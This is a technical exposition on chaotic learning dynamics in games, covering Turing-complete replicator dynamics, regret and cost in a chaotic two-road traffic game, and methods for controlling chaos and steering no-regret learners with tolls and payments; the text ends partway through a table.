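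The construction uses a known equivalence between replicator dynamics with $m$ actions and the Lotka–Volterra equations from ecology for $m-1$ species. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the growth rate of each species depends linearly on the numbers of all the others. The Lorenz equations contain products of variables, which don't fit that form directly. But treating each combination of variables that appears in the growth rates as its own species makes the growth rates linear. The extra species add dimensions, and the original motion takes place on a surface within the larger space.

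Polynomials can also approximate other smooth systems. Andrade and colleagues proved that replicator dynamics in some game can follow essentially any smooth system to any chosen accuracy for any chosen finite time. The game may need a huge number of actions, and the guarantee covers only a finite time, so the approximation may behave differently in the long run.

### Questions with no general method of answer

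If learning can imitate other systems, it may also imitate a computer. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite set of instructions and an unlimited memory tape, and a universal one can run any program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will stop, then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

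Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) proved in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* that replicator dynamics in a suitable game can simulate a universal Turing machine. They started from an existing polynomial system that simulates such a machine on a 17-dimensional sphere. They modified the system so that the sphere attracts nearby trajectories, shifted the sphere so that all its coordinates are positive, and converted the system into a game by the same method as before. The program and its input determine the players' starting strategy. The program stops with a given output exactly when the trajectory enters a corresponding region of strategies.

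A method that could always tell whether the learners will enter such a region would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, so no such method exists. The proof needs at most about $10^{17}$ actions per player, and Andrade and colleagues expect that far fewer would be enough.

This barrier differs from sensitivity to the start, which matters because the observer's knowledge is inexact. Even in these games, an observer who knew the start exactly and had unlimited computing power could work out where the learners will be after a billion units of time. But the observer may be unable to find out whether the learners will *ever* reach the region. A simulation can confirm that they arrive, but if they haven't arrived after a billion units, they might still arrive later, and no general test can rule that out. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves the same kind of undecidability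 for a ball bouncing around a flat table, again from an exactly specified start.

Strong chaos can limit computation. In *Computational Dynamical Systems*, Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) call a simulation of a Turing machine robust if it still gives the right answer after a small enough error in the starting state. They proved that Axiom A systems, a large class that includes the most uniformly chaotic systems, cannot robustly simulate a universal machine. They proved the same for systems that preserve volume in a space of finite volume. The volume-preserving systems fail because a robust machine needs infinitely many separate regions to count upwards without limit, and the dynamics must carry each region into the next. If volume never shrinks, each region must be at least as large as the one before, so a finite space cannot hold them all.

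This reasoning also applies to zero-sum rock-paper-scissors under replicator dynamics, which preserve volume and keep each trajectory inside a region of finite volume. Its chaotic trajectories are hard to forecast, but the system can't act as a robust universal computer. The games that Andrade and colleagues construct are not of this type, although their definition of simulation doesn't require robustness.

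Andrade and colleagues also say that convergence to equilibrium is undecidable in general, because it is a special case of asking whether a trajectory reaches a given set. This inference needs further argument, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable. The regions in their proof correspond to the outputs of programs, and the proof doesn't show that any of them surrounds an equilibrium. Convergence can still be decided for many games, such as potential games, where continuous-time learning converges.

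The theorem applies to continuous time. For MWU, the researchers proved a weaker result. Given any limit on the number of computing steps, a small enough learning rate lets MWU simulate all machines whose outcome is determined within that limit. Their bound on the difference between MWU and replicator dynamics grows exponentially, so no single learning rate works for every program. They left open whether MWU can simulate a universal machine in some other way.

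### Regret is predictable even when play is not

For replicator dynamics, the continuous-time bound on regret has a short proof. Dividing the rule by $x(a)$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln x(a)=v(a)-u(x).$$

The right-hand side is what the player would have gained at that moment by using action $a$ instead of the mixed strategy. Adding it up from time 0 to $T$ gives the regret against action $a$, which is

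$$\ln\frac{x_T(a)}{x_0(a)}\le\ln\frac{1}{x_0(a)},$$

because no probability exceeds 1. A player who starts with an even mix of 11 actions can never have regret above $\ln 11$, or about 2.4. The path between the start and time $T$ doesn't appear in the bound, so chaos can't weaken it. In the Lorenz game, Andrade and colleagues found that average regret quickly fell towards zero while the strategies moved along the chaotic attractor.

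Low regret puts a weak limit on the long-run record of play. If all players have vanishing average regret, that record approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are joint patterns of play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, note that in many games this set includes patterns that violate even the weakest standards of rational play. The guarantee is stronger in two-player zero-sum games, where vanishing regret makes the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

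When learners update in discrete steps at a fixed learning rate, even their average regret may not vanish. The usual bound for MWU includes a term that grows with the learning rate and does not shrink over time. In the two-road game, the remaining average regret has a simple formula.

### Average traffic, regret and cost

Each day, the log-odds of road 1 fall by $a(x_n-b)$, where $x_n$ is the share of drivers on that road and $b$ is the equilibrium share. If $z_n$ stands for the log-odds on day $n$, adding up $T$ days gives

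$$\frac1T\sum_{n=0}^{T-1}x_n-b=\frac{z_0-z_T}{aT}.$$

Chotibut and colleagues showed that once drivers react strongly enough to overshoot, every trajectory with traffic on both roads ends up in an interval bounded away from 0 and 1. The log-odds therefore stay bounded, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero and the average share converges to $b$.

The average share converges quickly. At $a=25$ and $b=0.4$, the log-odds stay between about −10.8 and 5.8, so the average share over $T$ days is within $0.67/T$ of 0.4. Starting shares of 0.300 and 0.301 led to very different traffic on the twelfth day, but both averages over the first 100 days must lie within 0.007 of 0.4.

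The average cost of each road also equals its equilibrium cost, because cost is proportional to load. If cost rises more than proportionally with load, the same sum implies only that the two roads cost the same on average, and the average share may differ from equilibrium.

The drivers still pay more than they would at equilibrium. The average cost per driver on a day when the share is $x$ is

$$N\big[(1-b)x^2+b(1-x)^2\big]=N\big[b(1-b)+(x-b)^2\big].$$

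A driver who always took the same road would pay $Nb(1-b)$ on average, whichever road it was. The difference is the average regret, so

$$\frac{R_T}{T}\to N\,\overline{(x-b)^2},$$

where the bar denotes the long-run average, if it exists. Multiplying the cost per driver by the number of drivers gives the social cost, whose ratio to its equilibrium value is

$$1+\frac{\overline{(x-b)^2}}{b(1-b)}.$$

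In the two-day cycle at $b=0.4$, the share alternates between 0.2 and 0.6, so $(x-b)^2$ is 0.04 every day. The excess cost is $0.04/0.24$, or one sixth of the equilibrium cost. With 85 units of traffic, the cost per trip is 20.4 at equilibrium and 23.8 in the cycle. A planner who measured only the average share would see 40% and might think the traffic was in equilibrium.

Standard equilibrium analysis would miss this loss. Economists often measure inefficiency by the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. Here that ratio is 1, because the equilibrium has the lowest possible social cost. But the actual average cost can approach twice that level when nearly everyone takes the same road on any given day. It can't exceed twice that level, because a share between 0 and 1 with average $b$ has a variance of at most $b(1-b)$. The five-day cycle at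 $a=50$ reaches a ratio of about 1.98.

Chotibut and colleagues also used the interval that eventually contains every trajectory to bound the variance, so a planner could calculate an upper limit on the excess cost without simulating the traffic. At $a=8.96$ the bound gives an excess of at most 29%, compared with the actual 17%. At $a=25$ the bound is almost 100%, which is hardly better than the general limit.

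### Natural invariant measures

To calculate the actual cost when traffic is chaotic, we need to know how often each share occurs. We can get this from a natural invariant measure, which is the long-run distribution of states reached from typical starting points in some region. For an attracting cycle, it gives equal weight to every point on the cycle.

The logistic map at $r=4$ has a chaotic example with a known formula, in which the fraction of time spent below $x$ is

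$$\frac2\pi\arcsin\sqrt x.$$

A typical population spends about 20% of its time below a tenth of its maximum. Two populations that start close together soon reach these lows at different times, but if both are typical, they spend the same share of time at them in the long run.

In their 2026 paper on the two-road game, Bielawski and colleagues use such measures to calculate the long-run average of any continuous function of the share, including regret and social cost. They prove that a quantity that is linear in the share averages to its equilibrium value. A convex quantity, such as social cost, averages at least its equilibrium value. The size of any excess depends on the measure, which researchers usually have to estimate by simulation.

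Rounding errors make a long simulation follow the wrong trajectory, but its averages are often still right. In an example from Magri and colleagues, running the same fluid simulation on different numbers of processors soon produces completely different details, but the statistics should agree. Chotibut and colleagues expect simulations to produce the right long-run distribution if the map has an invariant measure with a density, meaning that sets of zero length have zero measure.

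### Where averages depend on the details

Even when long-run averages exist, they can depend on where the system starts. The two-road game with $a=26$ and $b=0.3868$ has attracting cycles of four and six days. The average share is 0.3868 on both cycles, but iterating the map gives an average social cost about 69% above equilibrium on the four-day cycle and about 75% above it on the six-day cycle. Bielawski and colleagues also found evidence that two chaotic regimes, each with its own distribution, coexist at some values of $a$ between 27 and 27.01.

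Small errors in the parameters matter too. Bielawski and colleagues mapped the behaviour for $a$ between 32.02 and 32.1 while varying $b$ by less than 0.00005. Some settings in this tiny window had a single attracting cycle and others had two. When demand is high enough, an equilibrium share of 0.4 leads to a five-day cycle, while a share of 0.401 leads to a 1,000-day cycle. A planner could never measure $b$ accurately enough to tell which pattern to expect. The average share is much less sensitive, changing only from 0.4 to 0.401.

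In exceptional cases, no algorithm can compute the long-run distribution. *Ulam meets Turing* (2025) constructs such cases in the logistic family, where they are rare. But *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012) proves that for a broad class of systems, adding a little random noise makes the basic long-run distributions computable at almost every noise level. Sampling noise may therefore make a learning system's long-run statistics easier to calculate, even though it makes an agent's next move harder to forecast.

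The theorems about regret and cost in the two-road game also depend on its state being a single number. With more roads or more kinds of agent, the long-run distribution may lie on a fractal set. Bielawski and colleagues leave open how to compute that distribution efficiently and how such distributions differ between MWU and other learning rules, such as Q-learning.

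## How is chaos controlled in physics, and does the method work on learners?

Physicists control chaos by waiting until a system comes close to a regular orbit that it can't stay on by itself, then keeping it there with small corrections. Each correction requires forecasting only the next step, so the method works even when the prediction horizon is short. It has controlled a magnetic ribbon for days at a time, and in theory it works on the two-road game. It gets much harder to use when it has to steady many learners at once.

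Controlling chaos seemed impossible for a long time. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who argued in 1985 that small disturbances only turn one chaotic motion into another, and that John von Neumann had been wrong to think well-placed pushes could make unstable motion stable. Five years later, *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to do roughly what von Neumann had imagined.

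### Holding a system on one of its own orbits

A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many periodic orbits, all of them unstable. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) uses the logistic map at $r=3.8$ as an example, which has a fixed point at about 0.7368 and a two-step cycle through 0.3737 and 0.8894. A population exactly at the fixed point would stay there, but any small deviation grows. A typical chaotic trajectory eventually passes close to every periodic orbit, so an operator who wants a particular orbit can wait for the system to come near it.

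The operator first chooses the orbit that performs best. For a fixed point of a one-dimensional map, the next step is to estimate two numbers. One is the slope $s$, the factor by which the map multiplies a small deviation $\delta$. The other is $g$, the effect that a small change in some adjustable parameter $p$ has on the next state. Close to the orbit,

$$\delta_{n+1}\approx s\,\delta_n+g\,\Delta p_n,$$

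so the change $\Delta p_n=-s\,\delta_n/g$ cancels the deviation. The operator sets a limit on $\Delta p$ and leaves the system alone until the required change is within it. From then on, the operator measures the state and corrects it at every step.

At the fixed point of the logistic map, $s=-1.8$ and, with $r$ as the adjustable parameter, $g=0.194$. Suppose the population is 0.005 too high. Left alone, it would be 0.009 too low at the next step. Raising $r$ from 3.8 to 3.846 for that one step brings the population to 0.7366 instead.

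The operator can do all of this without knowing the system's equations. They can find the orbits and their slopes by looking in recorded data for places where the system nearly repeats itself, and they can estimate $g$ by making small trial changes in $p$. In more than one dimension, an unstable fixed point usually attracts along some directions and repels along others, so the operator only has to push the next state onto an attracting direction. The state then moves toward the fixed point on its own.

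Smaller corrections make the wait longer. In a one-dimensional map, halving the largest allowed correction typically doubles the average wait. In two dimensions, the wait grows faster. For the Hénon map, a standard two-dimensional example, Ott and colleagues' formula implies that cutting the limit to a tenth makes the wait about 15 times longer. Their simulations, with 128 random starts per setting, followed the predicted trend with considerable scatter.

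Chaos can be an advantage for control. If a system is on a stable cycle, a small change to a parameter only shifts that cycle slightly. A chaotic system has many orbits, and the operator can switch between them without rebuilding the system. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott and Spano (1995) call it a paradox that the sensitivity which prevents long-range prediction also lets tiny perturbations control the system.

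### Ribbons, circuits and hearts

William Ditto and colleagues ran the first laboratory test of the method in 1990, on a metal ribbon 10 centimetres long that swayed chaotically in an oscillating magnetic field. They estimated the map from 2,350 recorded points and controlled the ribbon by adjusting the steady part of the field. Boccaletti and colleagues report that Ditto's team held the ribbon on a one-period orbit for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours, with perturbations of at most 9%.

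E. R. Hunt stabilised short orbits in a simple diode circuit with corrections of about 0.5%, but orbits more than 20 oscillations long needed about 10%. The larger corrections visibly distorted the orbits, so Hunt was partly creating new behaviour, not just selecting from the circuit's existing orbits.

Two other experiments had problems that also matter for learners. Rajarshi Roy's group steadied a laser, but when the laser was strongly chaotic, they lost control as soon as its pump power changed and had to retune the controller. In rabbit heart muscle, researchers could trigger a beat early but couldn't delay one, though they still obtained a regular three-beat rhythm.

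### A toll for the two-road game

The routing map is a good test of the method because its state is a single number. The calculation below uses $a=31.047$ and $b=0.374875$, close to where Bielawski and colleagues found evidence of lasting irregularity. At a learning rate of 0.1, these values correspond to a demand of $N\approx295$. Bielawski and colleagues didn't study control, so the calculation is an illustration rather than a published result.

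A planner wants to hold the traffic at its equilibrium, where the total cost is lowest. The slope there is $1-a\,b(1-b)\approx-6.28$, so each day a small deviation changes sign and becomes more than six times larger. If the planner charges a toll $t$ on road 1, the cost difference that drivers react to becomes

$$N(x-b)+t=N\Big[x-\Big(b-\frac tN\Big)\Big].$$

The toll therefore has the same effect as lowering $b$ by $t/N$. Raising $b$ by $\Delta b$ raises the next day's share by about $7.28\,\Delta b$, so

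$$\delta_{n+1}\approx-6.28\,\delta_n+7.28\,\Delta b_n,$$

and the planner can cancel the deviation with $\Delta b_n=0.863\,\delta_n$.

When road 1 is too crowded, the planner has to raise $b$, which means charging a negative toll, or subsidy, for using that road. Without the subsidy, far too many drivers would leave road 1 at once. The subsidy offsets most of the cost difference between the roads, so about the right number switch.

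Suppose the planner never shifts $b$ by more than 0.002. The control then acts only when the share is within about 0.0023 of equilibrium, and the largest payment is 0.59 per trip, less than 1% of the equilibrium trip cost of 69. Starting 0.002 above equilibrium, the shares on road 1 are:

| Day | No control | With control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3769 | 0.3769 |
| 1 | 0.3624 | 0.3749 |
| 2 | 0.4557 | 0.3749 |
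| 3 | 0.0638 | 0.3749 |

After the first day the remaining deviation is about two millionths, and the payments practically stop.

The planner first has to wait for the traffic to come this close. If the share were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that would take more than 200 days on average. The wait is shorter at these particular values because one of the map's turning points, at a share of about 0.967, lands on the equilibrium five days later. The map is nearly flat around a turning point, so it sends nearby shares to almost the same value. A share of 0.96, for example, leads to almost 0, then 0.034, 0.999, almost 0 again, and 0.375. Any day with between about 95% and 98% of the traffic on road 1 is followed five days later by a share close enough to the equilibrium for the planner to act. Most chaotic settings wouldn't have such a shortcut.

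The planner doesn't need to know exactly how strongly drivers react. With the same correction factor of 0.863, the equilibrium stays stable for any $a$ up to about 62, twice the assumed value. However, the planner must locate the equilibrium precisely, because an error in $b$ or in the measured share leads to correcting a deviation that isn't there, and the next day's share is then off by 6.28 times the error. To keep the share within the window, these errors together have to be below about 0.0003.

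The toll also has to arrive in time. The planner must count the day's traffic and settle the payment before drivers update their strategies. If the correction comes a day late, the deviation follows

$$\delta_{n+1}=s\,\delta_n+c\,\delta_{n-1},$$

where $c$ is the strength of the late correction. The solutions combine two parts, each multiplied by its own factor every day, and the two factors add up to $s$. Both must be smaller than 1 in size for the deviation to die out, so $s$ must lie between $-2$ and 2. Claussen (2002), in *Stability borders of feedback control of delayed measured systems*, derived this limit and showed that with a delay of $\tau$ steps it shrinks to $1+1/\tau$. At a slope of $-6.28$, no late toll of this simple form can work. A planner with a good model could get around this by calculating today's share from yesterday's share and toll, since Claussen notes that a controller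 which takes its own earlier corrections into account can overcome the limit.

### Feedback without a model

In 1992 the physicist Kestutis Pyragas proposed a method that requires the operator to know only the orbit's period, not its location. The operator compares the current state with the state one period earlier and applies a correction proportional to the difference. Once the system is on the orbit, the difference is zero, so the correction vanishes.

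This would suit a planner who can't measure $b$ to within 0.0003. For a fixed point of a one-dimensional map, the simplest version adds $K(x_n-x_{n-1})$ to the next state, which gives

$$\delta_{n+1}=s\,\delta_n+K(\delta_n-\delta_{n-1}).$$

Trying a solution of the form $\delta_n=\mu^n$ leads to

$$\mu^2-(s+K)\,\mu+K=0.$$

The deviation dies out if both solutions for $\mu$ are smaller than 1 in size. Their product is $K$, so $K$ must lie between $-1$ and 1. The left-hand side must also be positive at $\mu=1$ and at $\mu=-1$, which requires

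$$1-s>0\quad\text{and}\quad1+s+2K>0.$$

Since $K$ is below 1, the second condition can hold only if $s>-3$. The method therefore works only for slopes between $-3$ and 1.

When the slope is just above 1, a deviation grows slowly without changing sign, so successive states are almost the same and the feedback, which depends on their difference, is weak. When a deviation flips sign every step, the difference is twice the deviation, so a $K$ below 1 can offset at most two units of slope. This moves the lower end of the stable range from $-1$ to $-3$.

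The routing map's slope of $-6.28$ is far outside this range. For $b=0.4$, the slope passes $-3$ at about $a=16.7$, where uncontrolled traffic still follows a four-day cycle. So plain delayed feedback would steady the drivers while their behaviour is fairly regular, but fail before it becomes chaotic. *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* describes this as a general weakness of the method, which eventually stops stabilising any given orbit as a system moves deeper into chaos.

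Morgül (2009), in *A New Generalization of Delayed Feedback Control*, extends the range by using a prediction instead of the past. The controlled system moves to a weighted average of its current state and the state that the map $f$ would produce next:

$$x_{n+1}=\frac{f(x_n)+K\,x_n}{K+1}.$$

The slope becomes $(s+K)/(K+1)$, and some choice of $K$ can bring its size below 1 unless $s$ is exactly 1. For the routing map, $K=6.28$ makes the slope zero. The planner no longer needs to know $b$ separately, but has to know the learning rule, because calculating $f(x_n)$ requires a model of how the drivers will react. Morgül's version for longer cycles can't stabilise a cycle if the product of the slopes along it is above 1.

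### Two firms that overreact

Delayed feedback does better in some economic models. In a Cournot duopoly, two firms each choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Let $m$ be the price at zero output minus the cost of producing one unit, and choose units so that each extra unit of output lowers the price by 1. Firm 1 then earns $q_1(m-q_1-q_2)$. In one common model of firms with limited information, each firm raises its output if producing slightly more would be profitable and lowers it otherwise:

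$$q_1\to q_1+v\,q_1\,(m-2q_1-q_2),$$

and likewise for Firm 2. The number $v$ sets how quickly they adjust. If both firms start with the same output $q$, they stay identical and follow

$$q\to q\,(1+vm-3vq).$$

This is the logistic map again, with $r=1+vm$. The equilibrium output is $m/3$, and chaos first appears at about $vm=2.57$.

At $vm=3$, which corresponds to $r=4$, average output is a third below equilibrium, as it was for the automated bidder that followed the same map. The firms' average profits and the consumers' average surplus (the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay) are also a third below equilibrium, so both groups would gain from control.

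The slope at equilibrium is $1-vm=-2$, within the range where delayed feedback works. A regulator could subsidise each unit by $K$ times the latest rise in average output per firm, or tax it by $K$ times the latest fall. Any $K$ between 0.5 and 1 would return firms that are near equilibrium to it. The regulator wouldn't need to know the firms' costs, or even the equilibrium. As with the toll, the subsidy rewards firms for a rise in output that they are about to reverse too sharply.

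Even two firms are harder to control than one. While they move chaotically at $vm=3$, a small difference between their outputs grows by about a third per period on average, so firms that start almost alike drift apart. The regulator therefore has to wait until both are near equilibrium at the same time. Once they are, the difference between them shrinks away on its own.

### Waiting for many learners

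With many learners, the wait can become impractically long. If control works only within 1% of the system's range in every direction, a trajectory that wanders over a $D$-dimensional attractor takes on the order of $100^D$ steps to get close enough by chance. This is a hundred steps for $D=1$, a million for $D=3$ and $10^{20}$ for $D=10$, and the attractors in large random games can have even higher dimension. These estimates are somewhat too high because the state can be less accurate along directions in which errors shrink by themselves. An operator can also shorten the wait by orders of magnitude by nudging the system towards the orbit, as Boccaletti and colleagues describe, but this requires a model that is accurate far from the orbit.

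For some learners, waiting for a chaotic trajectory to approach the equilibrium wouldn't help. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors under replicator dynamics, the conserved quantity keeps the trajectory away however long it runs. An operator would have to push the players to the equilibrium, and small nudges would take a long time to get them there.

Li-Yorke chaos isn't enough for the method to work either. In the two-road game at $a=27$ and $b=0.4$, the traffic almost always settles into a three-day cycle, even though the system is formally chaotic. The cycle never comes near 0.4, so it doesn't help a planner to wait for the traffic to get there. A regular cycle can therefore be harder to control with small tolls than irregular traffic.

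The operator also needs enough controls. Boccaletti and colleagues describe a mechanical system with two positive Lyapunov exponents, a pair of connected rods that receive regular kicks. Researchers held it at several different fixed points in turn by varying the strength of the kicks by roughly 10%. One control was enough because it affected the unstable directions in different ways. This doesn't work when the options are identical. If drivers choose among three identical roads, every small imbalance between the roads grows at the same rate, so a single toll can correct only one kind of imbalance while another grows. The planner needs two tolls for three roads and nine for ten roads.

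### Noise and hidden strategies

Noise can knock a controlled system off its orbit. If the noise is always smaller than the window in which control works, it does no lasting harm. If it occasionally exceeds the window, the system wanders chaotically again until it happens to return to the window. Ott and colleagues consider control effective when the controlled periods are much longer than the waits between them.

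In the two-road game, any finite number of drivers produces noise. Suppose each driver picks a road at random with the same probability, and everyone learns from the resulting traffic. With a million drivers and the planner's corrections limited to 0.002, chance would break the control about once in four years. With 100,000 drivers, it would do so every three or four days. The planner could fix this by allowing corrections ten times as large, which would still cost at most about 9% of the price of a trip. Control would then very rarely fail with 100,000 drivers, but in a town with 1,000 it would again fail every few days.

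An agent's mixed strategy may be hidden, unlike traffic on a road, which is easy to count. Estimating a probability near 0.375 with a typical error of 0.0003 would take about 2.6 million independent actions. Physicists often reconstruct a hidden state from the recent history of one measured quantity, and this method could also work on learners. But the controller's interventions affect that history, so the reconstruction has to include them.

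### Learners who respond to the controller

A ribbon's response doesn't depend on who is adjusting the magnet, but people and programs may change their behaviour once they notice that someone is paying them, so the slope the operator measured beforehand may no longer be right. The toll is robust to changes in how strongly drivers react, but not to drivers who try to influence the toll.

Suppose a delivery company controls 0.2% of the traffic in the two-road game. The traffic is at equilibrium, and the company's vans are on road 2. One morning it sends them all to road 1. The extra congestion raises the cost of road 1 by 0.37 per trip, but the planner responds to the crowding by paying a subsidy of 0.51. The company therefore pays 0.14 less per trip than it would have at equilibrium, so it gains by causing congestion.

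The company can't repeat this every day, because the other drivers soon make room for its vans. The planner can still avoid the problem by putting a toll on the emptier road instead of subsidizing the crowded one. Drivers who compare the two roads react only to the difference in cost, so the toll has the same steadying effect as the subsidy. The vans would then pay 0.37 more than at equilibrium and have no reason to switch.

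## Can a planner or a single player steer agents that keep learning?

A planner who can pay learning agents can often steer them to a chosen outcome, even in a chaotic game, because payments change which actions are worth choosing. A player who can only choose its own moves has less power. It can still steer some learners wherever it wants, but finding the most profitable way to play against them is computationally hard in general.

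The methods below push the agents from wherever they are, so the incentives may be as large as the stakes of the game, unlike the small corrections used in physics.

### A bonus for neglected actions

In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors under replicator dynamics, the product of all six probabilities never changes, so the players can't reach the even mix by themselves. A planner could get them there with a simple rule, which is an illustration rather than a published result. The planner adds $k(1-3x_i)$ to the payoff of each action $i$, where $x_i$ is the player's current probability of choosing it. This is a bonus for actions that the player uses less than a third of the time and a charge for the others. If $y_i$ is the other player's probability, the logarithm of the product now rises at the rate

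$$k\sum_i\big[(1-3x_i)^2+(1-3y_i)^2\big],$$

which is positive everywhere except at the even mix. The players therefore approach the equilibrium from every start that gives all actions some probability, including starts that would otherwise lead to chaos. With $k=0.1$, no bonus or charge exceeds 0.2 points, and small deviations from equilibrium halve about every seven units of time.

The planner makes no forecast, so the short prediction horizon doesn't matter. But the rule relies on this game's special structure, and the planner must know the equilibrium and see both mixed strategies at every moment.

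### Fit a model, plan ahead, measure again

Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, designed a more general method for a planner who doesn't know the learning rule. It has four steps:

1. The planner watches the agents briefly while adding small random incentives. Each sample records the agents' strategies, the incentives and how fast the strategies are changing.
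2. The planner fits a polynomial that predicts this change from the strategies and incentives. Many polynomials fit a handful of samples, so the planner considers only those that meet two conditions. Probabilities must remain valid, and each agent must move in a direction that doesn't lower its own payoff, given what the others are doing.
3. Using the fitted model, the planner looks for the sequence of incentives $\omega_n$ that minimises
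$$\sum_n\|x_n-x^*\|^2+\alpha\sum_n\|\omega_n\|^2+\beta\sum_n\|\omega_n-\omega_{n-1}\|^2.$$
The first term penalises distance from the target $x^*$, the second penalises large incentives and the third penalises sudden changes in them.
4. The planner applies only the first incentive in the sequence, measures the strategies again and makes a new plan.

Engineers call the last two steps model predictive control.

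Canyakmaz and colleagues tested the method on the chaotic version of rock-paper-scissors with a tie payoff of 0.25. The planner could change payoffs only when exactly one player chose rock, and by at most one point, which is as much as a win is worth. After 11 samples, the method steered the players to the even mix. The researchers then compared three kinds of model from 100 random starts:

| Model | Final error in each probability | Control cost |
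|---|---|---|
| Polynomial with the two conditions | 0.002 to 0.005 | 27 |
| Small neural network | 0.06 to 0.14 | 103 |
| Regression without the conditions | 0.19 to 0.24 | $7\times10^{34}$ |

The last cost can't describe real payments, since the incentives had a limit, so the calculation must have broken down.

This test was easier than the word "chaotic" suggests. Replicator dynamics in this game are polynomial, so the correct model was among the candidates. The even mix is also an easy target, because the conserved product keeps players who start near it nearby even without control. In matching pennies with a learning rule that isn't polynomial, the average final error was about 0.1 even with 50 samples. Results were also worse in 50 randomly generated stag hunts, where two players do best by cooperating but each has a safer option. The average final error was 0.18, which is what nine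 complete failures would produce.

### Why short forecasts are enough

Chaos makes long trajectories hard to forecast, but the learning rule behind each step can still be simple. Canyakmaz and colleagues fitted a rule with a mean squared error below $3\times10^{-7}$, which contradicts their claim that chaos makes it futile to estimate the learning rule accurately.

For this game, Sato and colleagues measured Lyapunov exponents of up to 0.049. At that rate, a small error grows about 18,000-fold over 200 units of time but only 5% over one unit. A planner who measures the strategies again after each unit starts every forecast with a small error. The method fails only if errors grow too large between measurements for the permitted incentives to correct.

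Frequent measurement is demanding, though. In these tests the planner saw the exact mixed strategies and knew all the payoffs, and four numbers described the whole state. Polynomial models quickly become unwieldy as variables are added, and Canyakmaz and colleagues leave larger systems to future work.

### Paying agents to ignore each other

A planner can also succeed without a model of the learning rule. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that each agent's average regret shrinks to zero. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the planner wants a particular equilibrium in which each agent plays a single target action. The planner pays an agent that plays its target action a small bonus $\alpha$ if all the others play theirs, and $1+\alpha$ if any of them doesn't. It pays nothing to an agent that plays any other action.

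In one version of the stag hunt, two hunters earn 1 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare earns 0.5 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone earns nothing. With the planner's payments, hunting stag earns $1+\alpha$ whether or not the other hunter joins in, compared with 0.5 for hare. The larger payment insures a hunter against hunting stag alone, and the planner rarely has to make it once both have learned to hunt stag.

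The same scheme works in any game where all players choose one action at the same time. It makes each player's target action better than every alternative by at least $\alpha$, whatever the others do. Agents still affect each other's payoffs but not which action is best, so one agent's learning can't turn another away from its target action. Under MWU, the log-odds of the target action against any other rise by at least $\eta\alpha$ each round, so the agents converge at any learning rate.

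For other rules, the guarantee depends on agents having low regret. Each round in which an agent avoids its target action adds at least $\alpha$ to its regret, so an agent with low regret can't do this often. A smaller bonus costs less but works more slowly. If regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the best choice of bonus makes both the average payment and the share of rounds off target shrink like $T^{-1/4}$. For two agents whose regret is at most $\sqrt T$, the bound guarantees an average payment below 0.1 and the target outcome in 95% of rounds after about ten million rounds. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds, though actual agents may learn faster.

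### What payments can't do

Zhang, Farina and colleagues also proved that no fixed total budget is enough in general. Their example has two equilibria, and the agents play the worse one whenever it remains an equilibrium under the planner's offers. If an offer makes it stop being an equilibrium, the agents can respond with actions for which the planner must pay more than half a point. A budget of $B$ therefore runs out after at most $2B$ such rounds, and the agents can go back to the worse equilibrium.

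This argument covers any behavior consistent with low regret, including the worst for the planner. A planner who knows that the agents follow replicator dynamics can do better. In the stag hunt above, once each hunter chooses stag more than half the time, the hunters converge to always choosing stag on their own, so the planner can stop paying them instead of paying forever.

Mixed equilibria are harder to steer agents to. Zhang, Farina and colleagues gave a game in which vanishing average payments can't steer agents to the best equilibrium because it is mixed. The planner can get around this by giving private advice. In rock-paper-scissors, it could draw a random action for each player, recommend it privately and pay the player a little for following the recommendation. Following the advice is then a single fixed strategy, so the earlier scheme applies, and the randomness comes from the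 planner's draws.

What the planner can observe also matters. In games where everyone makes one choice at the same time, seeing the actions is enough, because the payments depend only on those actions. In games with several moves, the planner may not see what agents would have done in situations that never came up. In that case, no fixed cap on individual payments works for every game. In a counterexample with $n$ agents, the planner can usefully pay an agent only in a situation that occurs once in $n(n+1)$ games. The payment must exceed $n/2$ to change the agent's behaviour, although the game's own payoffs never exceed 1. Steering becomes possible again if the cap can grow over time, but the bound on average payments over $T$ rounds shrinks only like $T^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

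### When the planner is unsure how agents learn

*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose next strategy depends only on their current strategy and rewards. The planner has a list of possible learning rules, one of which the agents actually use, but can't restart the agents to try again.

Huang and colleagues proved that a planner who knows the agents follow a discrete form of replicator dynamics can steer them from any fully mixed start, given enough time and large enough payments. If $\pi_t$ is an agent's current strategy and $\pi^*$ the target, the planner sets rewards so that each action's advantage is proportional to $\ln(\pi^*/\pi_t)$. The agent's log-odds then move a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the target's log-odds at every step. This also works in a game that would otherwise be chaotic, because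 the payments override the game's own incentives. If the target isn't an equilibrium, the planner has to keep paying to hold the agents there.

If the rule is unknown, the planner can first choose payments that reveal it and then start steering. In one stag hunt experiment, the agents' average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0. Huang and colleagues compared two fixed payment plans with one that updated its estimate of the learning rate as the agents responded:

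| Payment plan | Success and cost at 0.7 | Success and cost at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for 0.7 | 99%, 10.6 | 100%, 8.2 |
| Designed for 1.0 | 13%, 7.6 | 100%, 5.6 |
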